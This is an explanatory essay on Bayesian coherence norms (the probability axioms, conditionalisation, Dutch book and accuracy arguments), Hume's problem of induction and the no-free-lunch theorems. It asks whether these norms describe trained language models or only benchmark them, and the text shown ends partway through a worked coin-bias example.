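# Do coherence norms for rational credence describe trained AI systems, or only benchmark them?

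## Credences, coherence norms and what it means for a norm to describe a system

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how strongly people hold their beliefs. Bayesians express the strength of a belief as a number from 0 to 1, called a credence. A credence of 1 that it will rain tomorrow means certainty that it will, 0 means certainty that it won't, and 0.6 means mild confidence that it will. The field is named after Thomas Bayes, whose 1763 essay contained its two central ideas, a rule for how credences should fit together at one time and a rule for how they should change when evidence arrives.

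Philosophers developed these rules with human believers in mind. Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, now answer questions about what is likely, often with a number, and researchers check the answers against the same rules. It isn't obvious how the rules apply to such a system. They might accurately describe how a trained model forms its estimates. They might be a standard that the model is at fault for missing, or only a scale that evaluators use to rate it. Which answer is right depends partly on what the rules require and on how good the arguments for them are.

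### The two norms

The rule for a single time is that credences should obey the axioms of probability. Write $cr(A)$ for a believer's credence in a proposition $A$. The axioms are:

- $cr(A) \ge 0$ for every $A$;
- $cr(A) = 1$ if $A$ is a logical truth;
- $cr(A \text{ or } B) = cr(A) + cr(B)$ if $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true.

These imply that credence in rain and credence in no rain must sum to 1, because "rain or no rain" is a logical truth and its two halves cannot both be true. They also imply that if one proposition entails another, the first cannot get the higher credence. For example, nobody should be more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. Every logical truth must get credence 1, including those that nobody has yet proved.

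Real believers have no opinion on most propositions, and many Bayesians think that is fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a weaker version of the rule, which allows gaps in a believer's credences as long as the believer could fill them in to get a probability distribution without changing the existing numbers. From here on, this report calls a set of credences coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution. A coherence norm is any requirement on how credences fit together, at one time or across time, whatever the facts are.

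The rule for change is conditionalisation. A believer who learns $E$, and nothing more, should adopt as her new credence in each $A$ her old credence in $A$ conditional on $E$:

$$cr_{new}(A) = cr_{old}(A \mid E) = \frac{cr_{old}(A \text{ and } E)}{cr_{old}(E)}$$

Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether it will rain and whether her barometer will fall overnight. Her starting credences, called her prior, are 0.4 for a falling barometer with rain, 0.1 for a falling barometer without rain, 0.1 for a steady barometer with rain and 0.4 for a steady barometer without rain. Her credence in rain is therefore 0.5. In the morning she sees that the barometer has fallen. She sets both steady-barometer possibilities to zero and scales up the other two until they sum to 1, so 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.8 and 0.2, and her credence in rain is now 0.8. Of the two remaining possibilities, she still considers the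 rainy one four times as probable as the dry one, because the evidence fits both equally well. The rule requires only that she end up with the credences this procedure gives, whatever procedure she actually uses.

### Two arguments for coherence

Why should anyone obey the axioms? A second forecaster has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, so her credences sum to 1.2.

The older argument is about betting and goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937. Suppose she counts a bet as fair when its price equals her credence times the payout. She will pay 60 for a bet that returns 100 if it rains, and 60 for a bet that returns 100 if it doesn't. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so she spends 120, gets back 100 and loses 20 whether or not it rains. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the believer's own credences but together certain to lose her money. If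 her credences had summed to less than 1, say 0.4 and 0.4, a bookmaker could have bought both bets from her for 80 and collected 100.

The newer argument is based on accuracy rather than money. A true proposition has the value 1 and a false one has the value 0. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and its proposition's value, so lower is better. If it rains, the forecaster with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain scores $(1-0.6)^2 + (0-0.6)^2 = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52$. The total is the same if it stays dry. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have scored 0.50 in either case.

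| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the two bets | 120 | 120 |
| Payout | 100 | 100 |
| Brier score of 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Brier score of 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each argument rests on a theorem, and neither theorem contains the word "ought".

The Dutch book theorem is about betting prices. If a set of prices violates the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees one side a loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, that prices obeying the axioms allow no such set of bets, given some restrictions on which bets count. To reach a norm for credences, a philosopher has to add a principle that connects credences to the bets a believer should accept, and a premise that nobody should be open to a sure loss.

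Both additions are easy to doubt. Someone who hates the anxiety of gambling can be confident of rain and rightly refuse every bet on it. Someone with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus might take either of two 2-dollar bets but sensibly decline to take both, so bets that are acceptable separately need not be acceptable together. And as Alan Hájek has stressed, exposure to a sure loss is also exposure to a sure gain, since a generous bookmaker could buy the two bets from the forecaster for 120 and leave her 20 better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* retains a narrower conclusion, that incoherence is a defect of evaluation. The two bets together are certain to pay 100, but the forecaster's credences price them at 120, which is wrong even if no bookmaker ever offers her a bet. This argument would not apply to a believer whose credences played no part in valuing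 options.

The philosopher James Joyce put forward the accuracy argument in 1998. The forecaster's two credences can be plotted as a point on a square, with rain at one corner, (1, 0), and dry weather at the opposite corner, (0, 1). The coherent pairs all lie on the straight line between those corners. Moving from any point off the line straight towards it brings the point closer to both corners, which is why moving from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) improves accuracy whether or not it rains. Later work extended the result well beyond the Brier score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the general form, which covers every measure of accuracy that is continuous and "strictly proper", meaning that anyone with coherent credences expects them to score better than every alternative. On such a measure, for any incoherent set of credences,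 some coherent set is more accurate however the world turns out, and no alternative is more accurate than a coherent set in every case.

To get an "ought" from this, one must add that closeness to the truth is what makes credences good (or find some other reason to use such a measure), and that it is irrational to hold credences when others are sure to do better. These premises seem weaker than the betting argument's, but they are still substantive. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson challenged the argument in 2012 with a case like this. A trick coin has a known chance of 0.7 of landing heads, and a believer has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Many coherent pairs, such as (0.55, 0.45), have a better Brier score than hers however the coin lands, but every pair that does so gives up the 0.7. If she kept 0.7 for heads, her credence in tails would have to be below 0.6 to do better when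 the coin lands heads and above 0.6 to do better when it lands tails. She can therefore defend her incoherent credences on the grounds that each guaranteed improvement would contradict the one thing she knows about the coin. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew have both replied in defence of the accuracy argument.

Conditionalisation has its own versions of the two arguments. Suppose the forecaster with the barometer, whose credence in rain given a fall is 0.8, plans to move only to 0.6 if it falls. David Lewis devised a betting strategy that guarantees she loses money. At her current credences, she will pay 40 for a bet that returns 100 if the barometer falls and it rains, 40 for one that returns 80 if the barometer doesn't fall, and 10 for one that returns 20 if it does. She pays 90 in all. If the barometer doesn't fall, she collects 80. If it falls, she collects 20, and because her credence in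 rain is now 0.6, she will accept another 60 in return for agreeing to pay 100 if it rains. That agreement cancels the first bet, so she has again received 80 and lost 10. Bas van Fraassen noticed that the strategy relies on her having a plan, because the bookmaker has to know in advance how she will respond to the barometer. He can't use it against a forecaster who has no plan and just finds herself at 0.6 in the morning.

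Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed that a believer who uses a strictly proper measure of accuracy should expect to be most accurate by planning to conditionalise. By the forecaster's own prior, once the barometer falls, credences of 0.8 and 0.2 have a better expected Brier score (0.32) than credences of 0.6 and 0.4 (0.40). This result, too, is about plans, made when the believer knows which pieces of evidence might arrive and that exactly one of them will. The arguments for conditionalisation are therefore somewhat weaker than the arguments for the axioms, or at least they cover fewer situations.

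### Coherence, evidence and truth

Coherent credences can still be inaccurate. Someone standing under a clear desert sky with credence 0.95 in rain and 0.05 in no rain is coherent. If the day stays dry, her Brier score is 1.805, more than three times that of the incoherent forecaster at 0.6 and 0.6. The accuracy theorem guarantees only that no other set of credences scores better than hers in every possible case.

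The axioms constrain how credences relate to one another. Conditionalisation also ties credences to evidence. It is an evidence-relative norm, meaning that what it requires depends on what the believer has learned, not on what is true. The forecaster who moved to 0.8 when the barometer fell made no mistake, even if the day stays dry. Her new credence also depends on her prior, and philosophers have disputed since David Hume whether anything could justify one prior over another.

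A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about seven in ten of the days to which she gives a 0.7 chance of rain. Checking this requires a record of the weather, but anyone can check whether her credences are coherent from the credences alone. This makes coherence attractive to evaluators who don't know the right answers, but it also limits what they can learn from a good result.

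Coherence also differs from responding well to reasons. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, give the example of someone who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. We can tell that these beliefs conflict without knowing anything about his cooking. Fogal, in *Rational Requirements and the Primacy of Pressure*, gives a different kind of example, such as believing that the moon is made of cheese. That belief is unreasonable because nearly everyone has strong evidence against it, and someone who adjusted all his other opinions to fit it would be coherent but no more reasonable.

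A person can also be incoherent while responding sensibly to the evidence. In 1990, before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a mathematician might have had credence 0.9 in it. On a strict reading, the axioms require credence 1 in every necessary truth, so she would have been incoherent, even though her credence was a sensible response to what she knew.

Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, defend a deep distinction between the two kinds of rationality. Whether coherence matters for its own sake is less settled. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026) concedes that coherence requirements may have no normative significance on their own, and defends them as an inseparable part of a wider package that includes responsiveness to evidence. If that is right, a high coherence score on its own may have little value.

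### Describing, binding and benchmarking

A norm describes a system that conforms to it. A thermostat with its dial at 19 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer, so the rule "heat the room when it is below 19" describes the thermostat. That is a claim about behaviour, and anyone with a thermometer can test it. If the thermostat sticks one winter, the owner has a broken device on the wall, but nobody would accuse it of reasoning badly. (Whether a failure to do one's job could ever amount to bad reasoning is a harder question for AI systems, which also have jobs that somebody trained them to do.)

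A norm binds a system if the system is at fault when it violates the norm. Suppose a television forecaster announces at six o'clock that there is a 60 per cent chance of rain the next day, and at seven, through carelessness, that there is a 60 per cent chance the same day will be dry. The probability axioms don't describe her forecasts, but they still bind her, and her viewers are entitled to complain. Even if she broke the rule every evening, that wouldn't show she was exempt. If it did, Bayesian norms wouldn't bind any human, since nobody has perfectly coherent credences or is certain of every logical truth. Some critics draw roughly that conclusion, because they hold that "ought" implies "can". Bayesians commonly reply that an ideal can be worth approaching even when nobody reaches it.

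A norm benchmarks a system when somebody merely uses it to score the system. An examiner can mark any script against the answer key, even one from a passer-by who ticked boxes at random. The mark does measure how far the script is from the key, but it doesn't follow that the passer-by was obliged to answer correctly or had any opinions about the questions.

The same norm can describe a system, bind it and serve as a benchmark for it. A careful forecaster conforms to the probability axioms, would be at fault if she didn't, and may have an employer who scores her against them. But each claim needs its own support. Measurement can settle whether a norm describes a system, but whether the norm binds it depends on what kind of thing the system is, which test results alone can't settle. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a toaster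 to distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her. The standard doesn't apply to a toaster, so the toaster is arational.

The axioms can also describe a system more or less closely. A forecaster whose credences in rain and no rain sum to 1.01 is strictly incoherent, but the axioms describe her far better than they describe one whose credences sum to 1.2. A forecaster may also be coherent about the weather, where she gets daily practice, but incoherent about elections. So "the axioms describe this system" is too vague to test until we specify how closely and on which subjects.

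### Language models and their credences

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability it assigns to the tokens that actually came next. Over enough text, this moves the model's probabilities towards the patterns in what people wrote.

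Most models that the public uses then go through fine-tuning, a shorter stage that changes the weights again for a further purpose. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and developers train a second model to predict the ratings. The developers then use the second model's scores to adjust the first. Raters can reward an answer for being helpful, brief or true. After this stage, the output probabilities no longer simply track what people tend to write.

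In ordinary use, a language model's weights stay fixed while its context, the text it conditions on in one conversation or query, varies. "Learning $E$" can therefore mean two different things. $E$ may appear in the context, where it affects the model's answers for as long as it stays there, or further training may incorporate it into the weights.

A model's probabilities for the next token always sum to 1 because developers build the output layer that way. This does not guarantee that the model's credences are coherent, since credences are in propositions rather than tokens. To find a model's credence in rain and its credence in no rain, a researcher normally asks two questions, and nothing in the model's design ensures that the two answers sum to 1.

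Researchers elicit credences from a model in four main ways. They can ask the model to write a number. They can ask a yes-or-no question and read the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, which is how Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence. They can train a probe, a small separate program that estimates from the model's internal activity how probable the model takes a statement to be. Or they can offer the model a choice, such as one between two bets, and infer the credence from what it picks. These methods needn't agree. A model might write "70 per cent" but assign a probability of 0.9 to "yes" for the same question, so the axioms could describe its written numbers without describing its answer probabilities.

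## Hume's challenge to Bayesian norms

The forecaster in the barometer example moved to 0.8 because her prior treated a falling barometer as a sign of rain. Presumably she held that prior because rain had followed falls in the past. The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) what could justify taking the past as a guide, and found nothing that could. Later in the book he gave a second, less famous argument that anyone who thinks consistently about her own mistakes should end up believing nothing.

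### From the observed to the unobserved

In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume considers someone who sees a flame and expects heat. We can imagine a cold flame without contradiction, so reasoning alone can't produce this expectation. It comes from experience, because heat accompanied every flame we remember. But to infer that the next flame will be hot, we also need the principle that cases we haven't experienced resemble those we have, which commentators call the Uniformity Principle.

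Hume then looks for an argument to support the principle, and he recognises only two kinds. A demonstrative argument, like a proof in mathematics, would show that the principle couldn't be false. But we can conceive of a change in the course of nature, which Hume takes to show that such a change is possible. A probable argument would draw on experience, most obviously the uniformity of nature so far. Any such argument goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, so it already relies on the principle it is meant to support.

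Hume considers the suggestion that past flames show that fire has a power to heat, and that this power guarantees heat in future. He replies that past experience can show at most that those fires had the power at that time, not that this fire has it now. Anyone who appeals to experience to show that this fire has it will face the same question again.

Hume's own explanation is custom. When one thing has regularly accompanied another, the mind passes from the first to the second by habit, often without recalling any past case, just as a familiar word brings to mind the thing it stands for. He returned to the subject in the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), with the example of a man who believes his friend is in France because he has received a letter from him. The letter supports the belief only if letters continue to have their usual causes.

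Hume claimed that induction, the inference from observed to unobserved cases, has no independent rational warrant, but Millican (2012) argues in *Hume's 'Scepticism' about Induction* that he did not want us to stop using it. Hume relied on induction throughout his work, and in the *Enquiry* he asked what the extreme sceptic expected people to do instead, since they would soon die if they gave it up. On Millican's reading, Hume was attacking the assumption that we may trust a method only after somebody has justified it independently.

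### The regress of doubts

Hume observes in *Of scepticism with regard to reason* that people make mistakes even in arithmetic. A mathematician doesn't fully trust a new proof until she has gone over it several times and her colleagues have accepted it. So whatever we conclude, we should adjust our confidence for how often we have been wrong before. But our estimate of how often we have been wrong may also be wrong, which calls for a further adjustment, and so on without end. Hume thought that each adjustment must reduce our confidence, and that the result would be "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

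Nobody's beliefs actually fade like this, as Hume immediately pointed out. He thought we can no more stop judging than stop breathing, and that after the first couple of adjustments the reasoning becomes too strained to affect what we believe. That leaves open whether our beliefs *ought* to fade, and the probability axioms are some help with that question.

Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, imagine someone adding up the first thousand whole numbers by hand and getting 500,500. Let $A$ be the proposition that this total is right, $B$ the proposition that $A$ is probably true, $C$ the proposition that $B$ is probably true, and so on. Several well-known readers, including C. S. Peirce and W. V. Quine, took Hume to be multiplying probabilities. If each proposition has a credence of 0.9 given the next, ten levels of doubt reduce the credence in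 $A$ to $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35, and an endless series reduces it to 0.

This is a mistake about probability. The correct formula is the law of total probability, which follows from the axioms and the definition of conditional credence:

$$cr(A) = cr(A \mid B)\,cr(B) + cr(A \mid \text{not } B)\,cr(\text{not } B)$$

The multiplication leaves out the second term, which amounts to assuming that if $B$ is false, $A$ must be false too. But someone who was wrong to trust her arithmetic may still have reached the right total.

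Suppose her credence in $A$ is 0.9 given $B$ and 0.2 given not $B$, and the same two numbers apply at every level. If she treats $B$ as certain, her credence in $A$ is 0.9. If she then doubts $B$ but treats $C$ as certain, her credence in $B$ falls to 0.9 and her credence in $A$ becomes $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.83$. Each further level turns the previous value $x$ into $0.2 + 0.7x$, so the values approach 2/3, the solution of $x = 0.2 + 0.7x$.

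| Levels of doubt | Multiplying by 0.9 | Law of total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.830 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.781 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.723 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.676 |
| Without end | 0 | 2/3 |

Each new doubt has only 0.7 times the effect of the one before. Peijnenburg and Atkinson get the same pattern with other numbers. With 0.9 and 0.5, the value settles at 5/6. With 0.8 and 0.3, and a starting credence of 0.5, it rises to 3/5, so reflecting on one's own reliability can raise one's confidence. As the doubts become more remote, their influence shrinks toward zero, but the credence does not.

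This doesn't fully answer Hume. On the modern scale, credence 0 in $A$ would be certainty that the total is wrong, which isn't scepticism. Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, therefore takes Hume's "nothing" to mean indifference, or credence 0.5. With some numbers, such as 0.9 and 0.1, the formula does settle at exactly 0.5. So the axioms don't guarantee that belief will survive an endless series of doubts. They show only that fallibility alone isn't enough to destroy it, because the outcome also depends on how likely the total is to be right when the judgement in its favour is wrong.

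The procedure is odd in any case, because a coherent believer's credences satisfy the law of total probability throughout. If her credence in $B$ already reflects every doubt she has about her own reliability, considering $C$ doesn't change that credence, because the law only divides the same number into parts. The values in the table fall only because at each stage she treats the last proposition in the series as certain and then changes her mind.

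Millican's main objection is that reason never obliged her to start on the series. He imagines solving a quadratic equation with 1,000 dollars riding on the answer. He has got 95 per cent of such equations right in the past, so 50 dollars is a reasonable price for insurance against a mistake. If he wonders whether 95 per cent is correct, he should go back and count his old results again. A recount might give 97 per cent, and then his confidence should rise. (Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid had already objected that a favourable check ought to strengthen a belief.)

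Reflection at a higher level would help only if he had a record of his earlier estimates of his own reliability. If he knew that they had all been 3 points too high, he should lower his figure to 92 per cent and pay up to 80 dollars for the insurance. Even then he would have no reason to change his answer to the equation. He has no records for the level above that, so he could only guess.

Defenders of Hume's argument, such as William Morris, reply that it is dogmatic to assess our judgements and then refuse to assess the assessments. But it is not arbitrary to stop assessing where the evidence runs out. Hume himself proposed to judge our reasoning by its record of success. Endless doubt would do very badly by that test, because it would make us abandon answers that are right nine times out of ten. Hume left the argument out of the *Enquiry*, and Millican suspects Hume had noticed the problem.

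### Howson's answer on induction

The argument about induction is harder for a Bayesian to dismiss, because a believer can be coherent and never learn from experience what to expect. Suppose a barometer falls on ten nights, and the day after each fall is either rainy or dry. There are 1,024 possible sequences of rainy and dry days, and a forecaster gives each the same prior credence. After nine rainy days, only two sequences are left, one ending in rain and the other ending dry, so her credence in rain on the tenth day is still 0.5.

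A second forecaster thinks that rain has some fixed chance of following a fall, but has no idea what it is and spreads her credence evenly over every value from 0 to 1. After nine rainy days, her credence in a tenth is 10/11, or about 0.91, by a rule that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. A third forecaster might have a prior on which a run of rainy days makes a dry day more likely. All three obey the axioms and conditionalise. Hume's question is why anyone should have the second forecaster's prior rather than one of the others.

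John Maynard Keynes thought in 1921 that logic could answer Hume's challenge. He held that a body of evidence supports a hypothesis to a definite degree, and that this relation is as much a matter of logic as the one between the premises and conclusion of a proof. Ramsey replied that he couldn't see any such relations. He took the probability axioms to be laws of consistency for partial beliefs, as ordinary logic is for full beliefs, and consistency alone doesn't determine which premises to start from.

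Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, described the theory as a model of how opinion changes with experience, which he thought some people might call induction. But he also asked what rational basis we have for any belief about the unobserved, and a model of how opinion changes doesn't provide one. In *Hume's Problem* (2000), Colin Howson tried to turn the model into a solution. He left much of the detail unstated, and de Canson (2025) works it out from his remarks and their historical sources in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*.

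Howson models inductive reasoning on deduction, where a false conclusion drawn validly from false premises is not a fault in the logic. He treats the prior as the premises of an inductive argument, conditionalisation as the rule of inference and the new credences as the conclusion. The reasoning is sound if it follows the rule, whether or not the believer was entitled to her prior. Howson thinks the problem of induction doesn't require us to settle whether she was.

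To make sense of this separation, de Canson turns to Peirce, who held that inquiry can only start from the beliefs a person already has, prejudices included. A person can't set them all aside and justify them from nothing, but can ask how to amend them as new experience comes in. Howson's answer is to conditionalise.

Ramsey would not have agreed, although Howson cites him as a predecessor. Ramsey held that conditionalising gives justified credences only if the initial ones were justified, and he thought it meaningless to ask whether they were. He therefore looked for an inductive logic in habits of mind that lead mostly to true beliefs.

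### Whether priors deserve loyalty

De Canson's objection starts from an ambiguity in conditionalisation that the philosopher Christopher Meacham pointed out. Let $P$ be the statement that a believer has a certain prior, $Q$ the statement that she adopts the matching new credences when she learns $E$, and $O$ the words "it ought to be that". Conditionalisation could then mean either of two things:

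- Wide scope, $O(P \to Q)$: it ought to be that if she has the prior, she adopts the matching credences.
- Narrow scope, $P \to O(Q)$: if she has the prior, she ought to adopt the matching credences.

For the forecaster with the barometer, the wide-scope version counts against combining her prior with a morning credence of 0.6, but it doesn't settle which of the two she should give up. The narrow-scope version requires her to move to 0.8, because her prior leads to that credence.

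Howson wants a rule of inference that takes a believer from her prior to the credences she ought to adopt. Only the narrow-scope version of conditionalisation does that. De Canson notes that the Dutch book argument for conditionalisation and one of the accuracy arguments support only the wide-scope version. The main support for the narrow-scope version is Greaves and Wallace's argument from expected accuracy.

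De Canson next points out that conditionalising is conservative, because the narrow-scope rule requires a believer to keep as much of her prior as the new evidence allows. It is unclear why she should do so if the prior is mere prejudice. De Canson concludes that nobody can justify the rule without endorsing the priors it preserves, so Howson's two questions can't be separated.

The Bayesian then has two options. She can keep conditionalisation, but she must then justify her priors, and the axioms and conditionalisation give her no way to do so. Or she can keep treating induction as purely a matter of inference and give up conditionalisation as the rule, as Ramsey did.

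De Canson is right about the argument from expected accuracy, which calculates expected accuracy using the believer's own prior. On this calculation, the forecaster who never learns should stay at 0.5 even after nine rainy days. That recommendation has no authority if her prior has none.

Despite the dilemma, Howson could accept wide-scope conditionalisation and still model induction on deduction, because it is doubtful that deduction provides narrow-scope rules. Suppose a man believes that rain always follows a falling barometer, and that his barometer has just fallen. He needn't conclude that it will rain, since he might do better to drop the first belief. Logic rules out only the combination of accepting both premises and denying the conclusion. But Howson would then have to stop claiming that Bayesianism tells people what to infer from their evidence, and de Canson considers that claim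 the point of the whole project.

The wide-scope version also has a problem. By morning, the forecaster can no longer change the prior she held the night before. If she must avoid a combination and one half of it is already fixed, she seems to have no choice about the other half, so the requirement becomes the narrow-scope command again. A Bayesian can avoid this by applying the requirement to the evening, when the forecaster has both a prior and a plan for responding to the barometer and can still revise either. This fits the betting and accuracy arguments, which were about plans. But it also allows her to decide in the morning that her prior was unreasonable and start again.

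Someone could also deny that a prior needs a justification before it can have any authority. Peirce thought that the beliefs we already hold are in good standing until we find a real reason to doubt them. Millican finds a related idea in the *Enquiry*, where Hume seems to grant our faculties some initial trust and leaves it to the sceptic to give reasons for withdrawing it. A Bayesian who took this line could keep conditionalisation without first justifying her prior. But every prior would then have the same standing, including that of the forecaster who stays at 0.5 for ever and the one on which a dry day is overdue. She could explain why people should keep to their own outlook, but not why it is better to have an outlook that learns from experience, which is what Hume had asked. De Canson's verdict on Howson therefore holds, even if her dilemma isn't exhaustive.

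### Two readings of Hume

Howson claimed that his approach was Hume's own. Scholars disagree about whether Hume was describing human minds or judging them by a standard that binds them, and Howson's claim depends on the answer. Descriptivists, such as Don Garrett and David Owen, think Hume was doing something like cognitive science. On their reading, he asks which part of the mind leads us from seeing a flame to expecting heat, and he finds that it is custom. Normativists, from Bertrand Russell to Millican, think he asks whether our beliefs about the unobserved are justified.

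Hume's wording supports both sides. He asks whether reason or association "determines" us to expect the heat, which sounds like a question about causes. But he rejects the appeal to hidden powers because it has "no just foundation". Bad arguments often persuade people, so a circular argument may still help produce our beliefs even though it fails to justify them. A descriptivist might answer that by "reason" Hume means a faculty that works only through good arguments, so finding no good argument does settle the causal question.

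Readers disagree in a similar way about the regress of doubts. Ressler (2007), in *Seven Theses Concerning Hume's Skepticism with Regard to Reason*, reads it as a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes an assumption by deriving something false from it. If belief came from reasoning alone, the endless doubts would destroy it. People go on believing, so belief must depend partly on feeling and habit. On this reading, the regress supports a theory of how minds work, and Hume does say he presented it for that purpose. Millican objects that the reductio succeeds only if reason obliges us to keep doubting. If it doesn't, even a mind that formed beliefs by reasoning alone could stop after the first check and keep them. So the descriptive conclusion depends on a false normative premise.

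On either reading, even if Hume was right that custom produces our expectations, it doesn't follow that we *should* expect what custom leads us to expect, or that the Bayesian rules describe us badly. A creature that formed all its expectations by habit, and had no reasons for them, could still adjust them exactly as conditionalisation requires.

### No free lunch

Hume's problem has a counterpart in the mathematics of machine learning. A learning algorithm takes in examples and produces a rule for predicting new cases. Many rules will fit any given set of examples, and the algorithm's inductive bias is whatever leads it to choose one over the others. The no-free-lunch theorems concern how well such algorithms can do without any assumption about the world. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) summarizes them as showing that all learning algorithms have the same average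 performance over all possible data sets.

The ten falling barometers show why. Suppose an algorithm is given the weather after the first nine falls and predicts the weather after the tenth. Exactly two of the 1,024 sequences fit any record of the first nine days, one with rain on the tenth day and one without, so the prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Over all the sequences, the algorithm is therefore right exactly half the time, whether it predicts that the pattern will continue or always predicts a change, and tossing a coin would do just as well on average.

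The average in this calculation gives every sequence equal weight, which is the prior of the forecaster who never learned. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* objects that the theorems ignore the structure of the actual world, and that their apparent conclusion, that general learning is futile, contradicts our experience. The objection is fair in one respect, because equal weighting assumes that the past carries no information about the future, and nobody has justified that assumption either. But the appeal to experience does not answer Hume, because the success of learning so far is a fact about observed cases, and he asked what such facts have to do with unobserved ones.

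The same work describes two ways to supply the missing assumption. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell explicitly assumed that a rule which fits enough examples will also fit new ones, which the work notes is close to Hume's Uniformity Principle. Alternatively, if we prefer the simplest theory that fits the examples and assume that environments tend to be structured, we can prove that inductive learning works. In both cases the assumption plays the same role for the algorithm as the second forecaster's prior did for her.

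In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), Sterkenburg and Grünwald use this parallel to defend learning theory. They argue that the sceptical conclusion depends on picturing an algorithm as going from data alone to a prediction. Many standard algorithms also need a model, a set of candidate rules that the user supplies for the problem. The bias is then in the model, and we can justify the algorithm relative to that model. For example, given enough data, a good algorithm will probably find a rule almost as accurate as the best one in the set.

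This is close to the justification Howson wanted for conditionalisation, one that doesn't depend on first justifying the method's starting point. It has the same limitation, because it gives no reason to expect any rule in the set to be good. The usual guarantees of this kind also assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which is a version of the Uniformity Principle.

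## The view that training on prediction produces Bayesian believers

A learning algorithm needs some bias before it can learn anything, and conditionalisation can't supply a prior. People who build neural networks suggest that the bias could come from training. A network trained on many different prediction problems can learn both what to expect from the next problem and how to update as evidence arrives, without anyone writing down a prior or programming Bayes' rule. This doesn't answer Hume's problem of induction, because the training problems are observed cases like any others. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) set out the argument in a general form in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* and suggested that principles of rationality may emerge from training and need not be there from the start. If they are right, there is a mathematical reason to expect coherence norms to describe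 well-trained predictors.

### Why the best predictor conditionalises

Suppose a designer produces each training sequence by picking a task $\theta$ at random, with probability $P(\theta)$, and the task generates a sequence of symbols $x$ with probability $P(x \mid \theta)$. The predictor sees the symbols one at a time, without being told which task they came from. Before each symbol, it assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. The product of the probabilities it assigned to the symbols that actually occurred is $\pi(x)$, its probability for the whole sequence.

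The log loss is the penalty $-\log \pi(x)$. It is small when the predictor gave the sequence a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Developers use the same penalty to pretrain language models. Averaged over all tasks and sequences, it is

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_x P(x \mid \theta)\,[-\log \pi(x)] = -\sum_x P(x)\log \pi(x)$$

where $P(x) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)P(x \mid \theta)$ is the overall frequency of the sequence $x$ across tasks. A predictor that used these frequencies as its own probabilities would have an average loss of $-\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$. Any other predictor's loss exceeds this by

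$$\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{\pi(x)} \ge 0$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. With natural logarithms, $\log z \le z - 1$ for every positive $z$. Substituting $\pi(x)/P(x)$ for $z$ shows that the negative of the divergence is at most $\sum_x [\pi(x) - P(x)]$, which is at most 0 because probabilities sum to 1. The divergence equals 0 only if $\pi(x) = P(x)$ for every sequence that can occur. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) presents the result as a fact about the excess loss of any predictor.

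The mixture $P(x)$ may look like a fixed average that can't adapt to the task at hand. But consider its probability for the next symbol $x_t$, given the earlier symbols $x_{<t}$:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

The formula weights each task's forecast by $P(\theta \mid x_{<t})$, which comes from conditionalising the prior $P(\theta)$ on the symbols so far. Statisticians call this weighted average the posterior predictive distribution. The predictor with the lowest possible log loss therefore forecasts exactly like a Bayesian whose prior matches the true frequencies of the tasks.

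The evidence here is what the network has in its context. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) points out that a network at this optimum adapts only through its internal activity, while its weights stay fixed. The derivation doesn't cover how the weights should change if someone later trains the network on new facts.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Let each task be a coin, and let the designer choose its chance of heads, $p$, evenly from 0 to 1. The second forecaster in the barometer example had the same prior. A coin with chance $p$ produces heads, heads, tails, heads with probability $p^3(1-p)$, and averaging this over all coins gives

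$$\int_0^1 p^3(1-p)\,dp = \frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{5} = \frac{1}{20}$$

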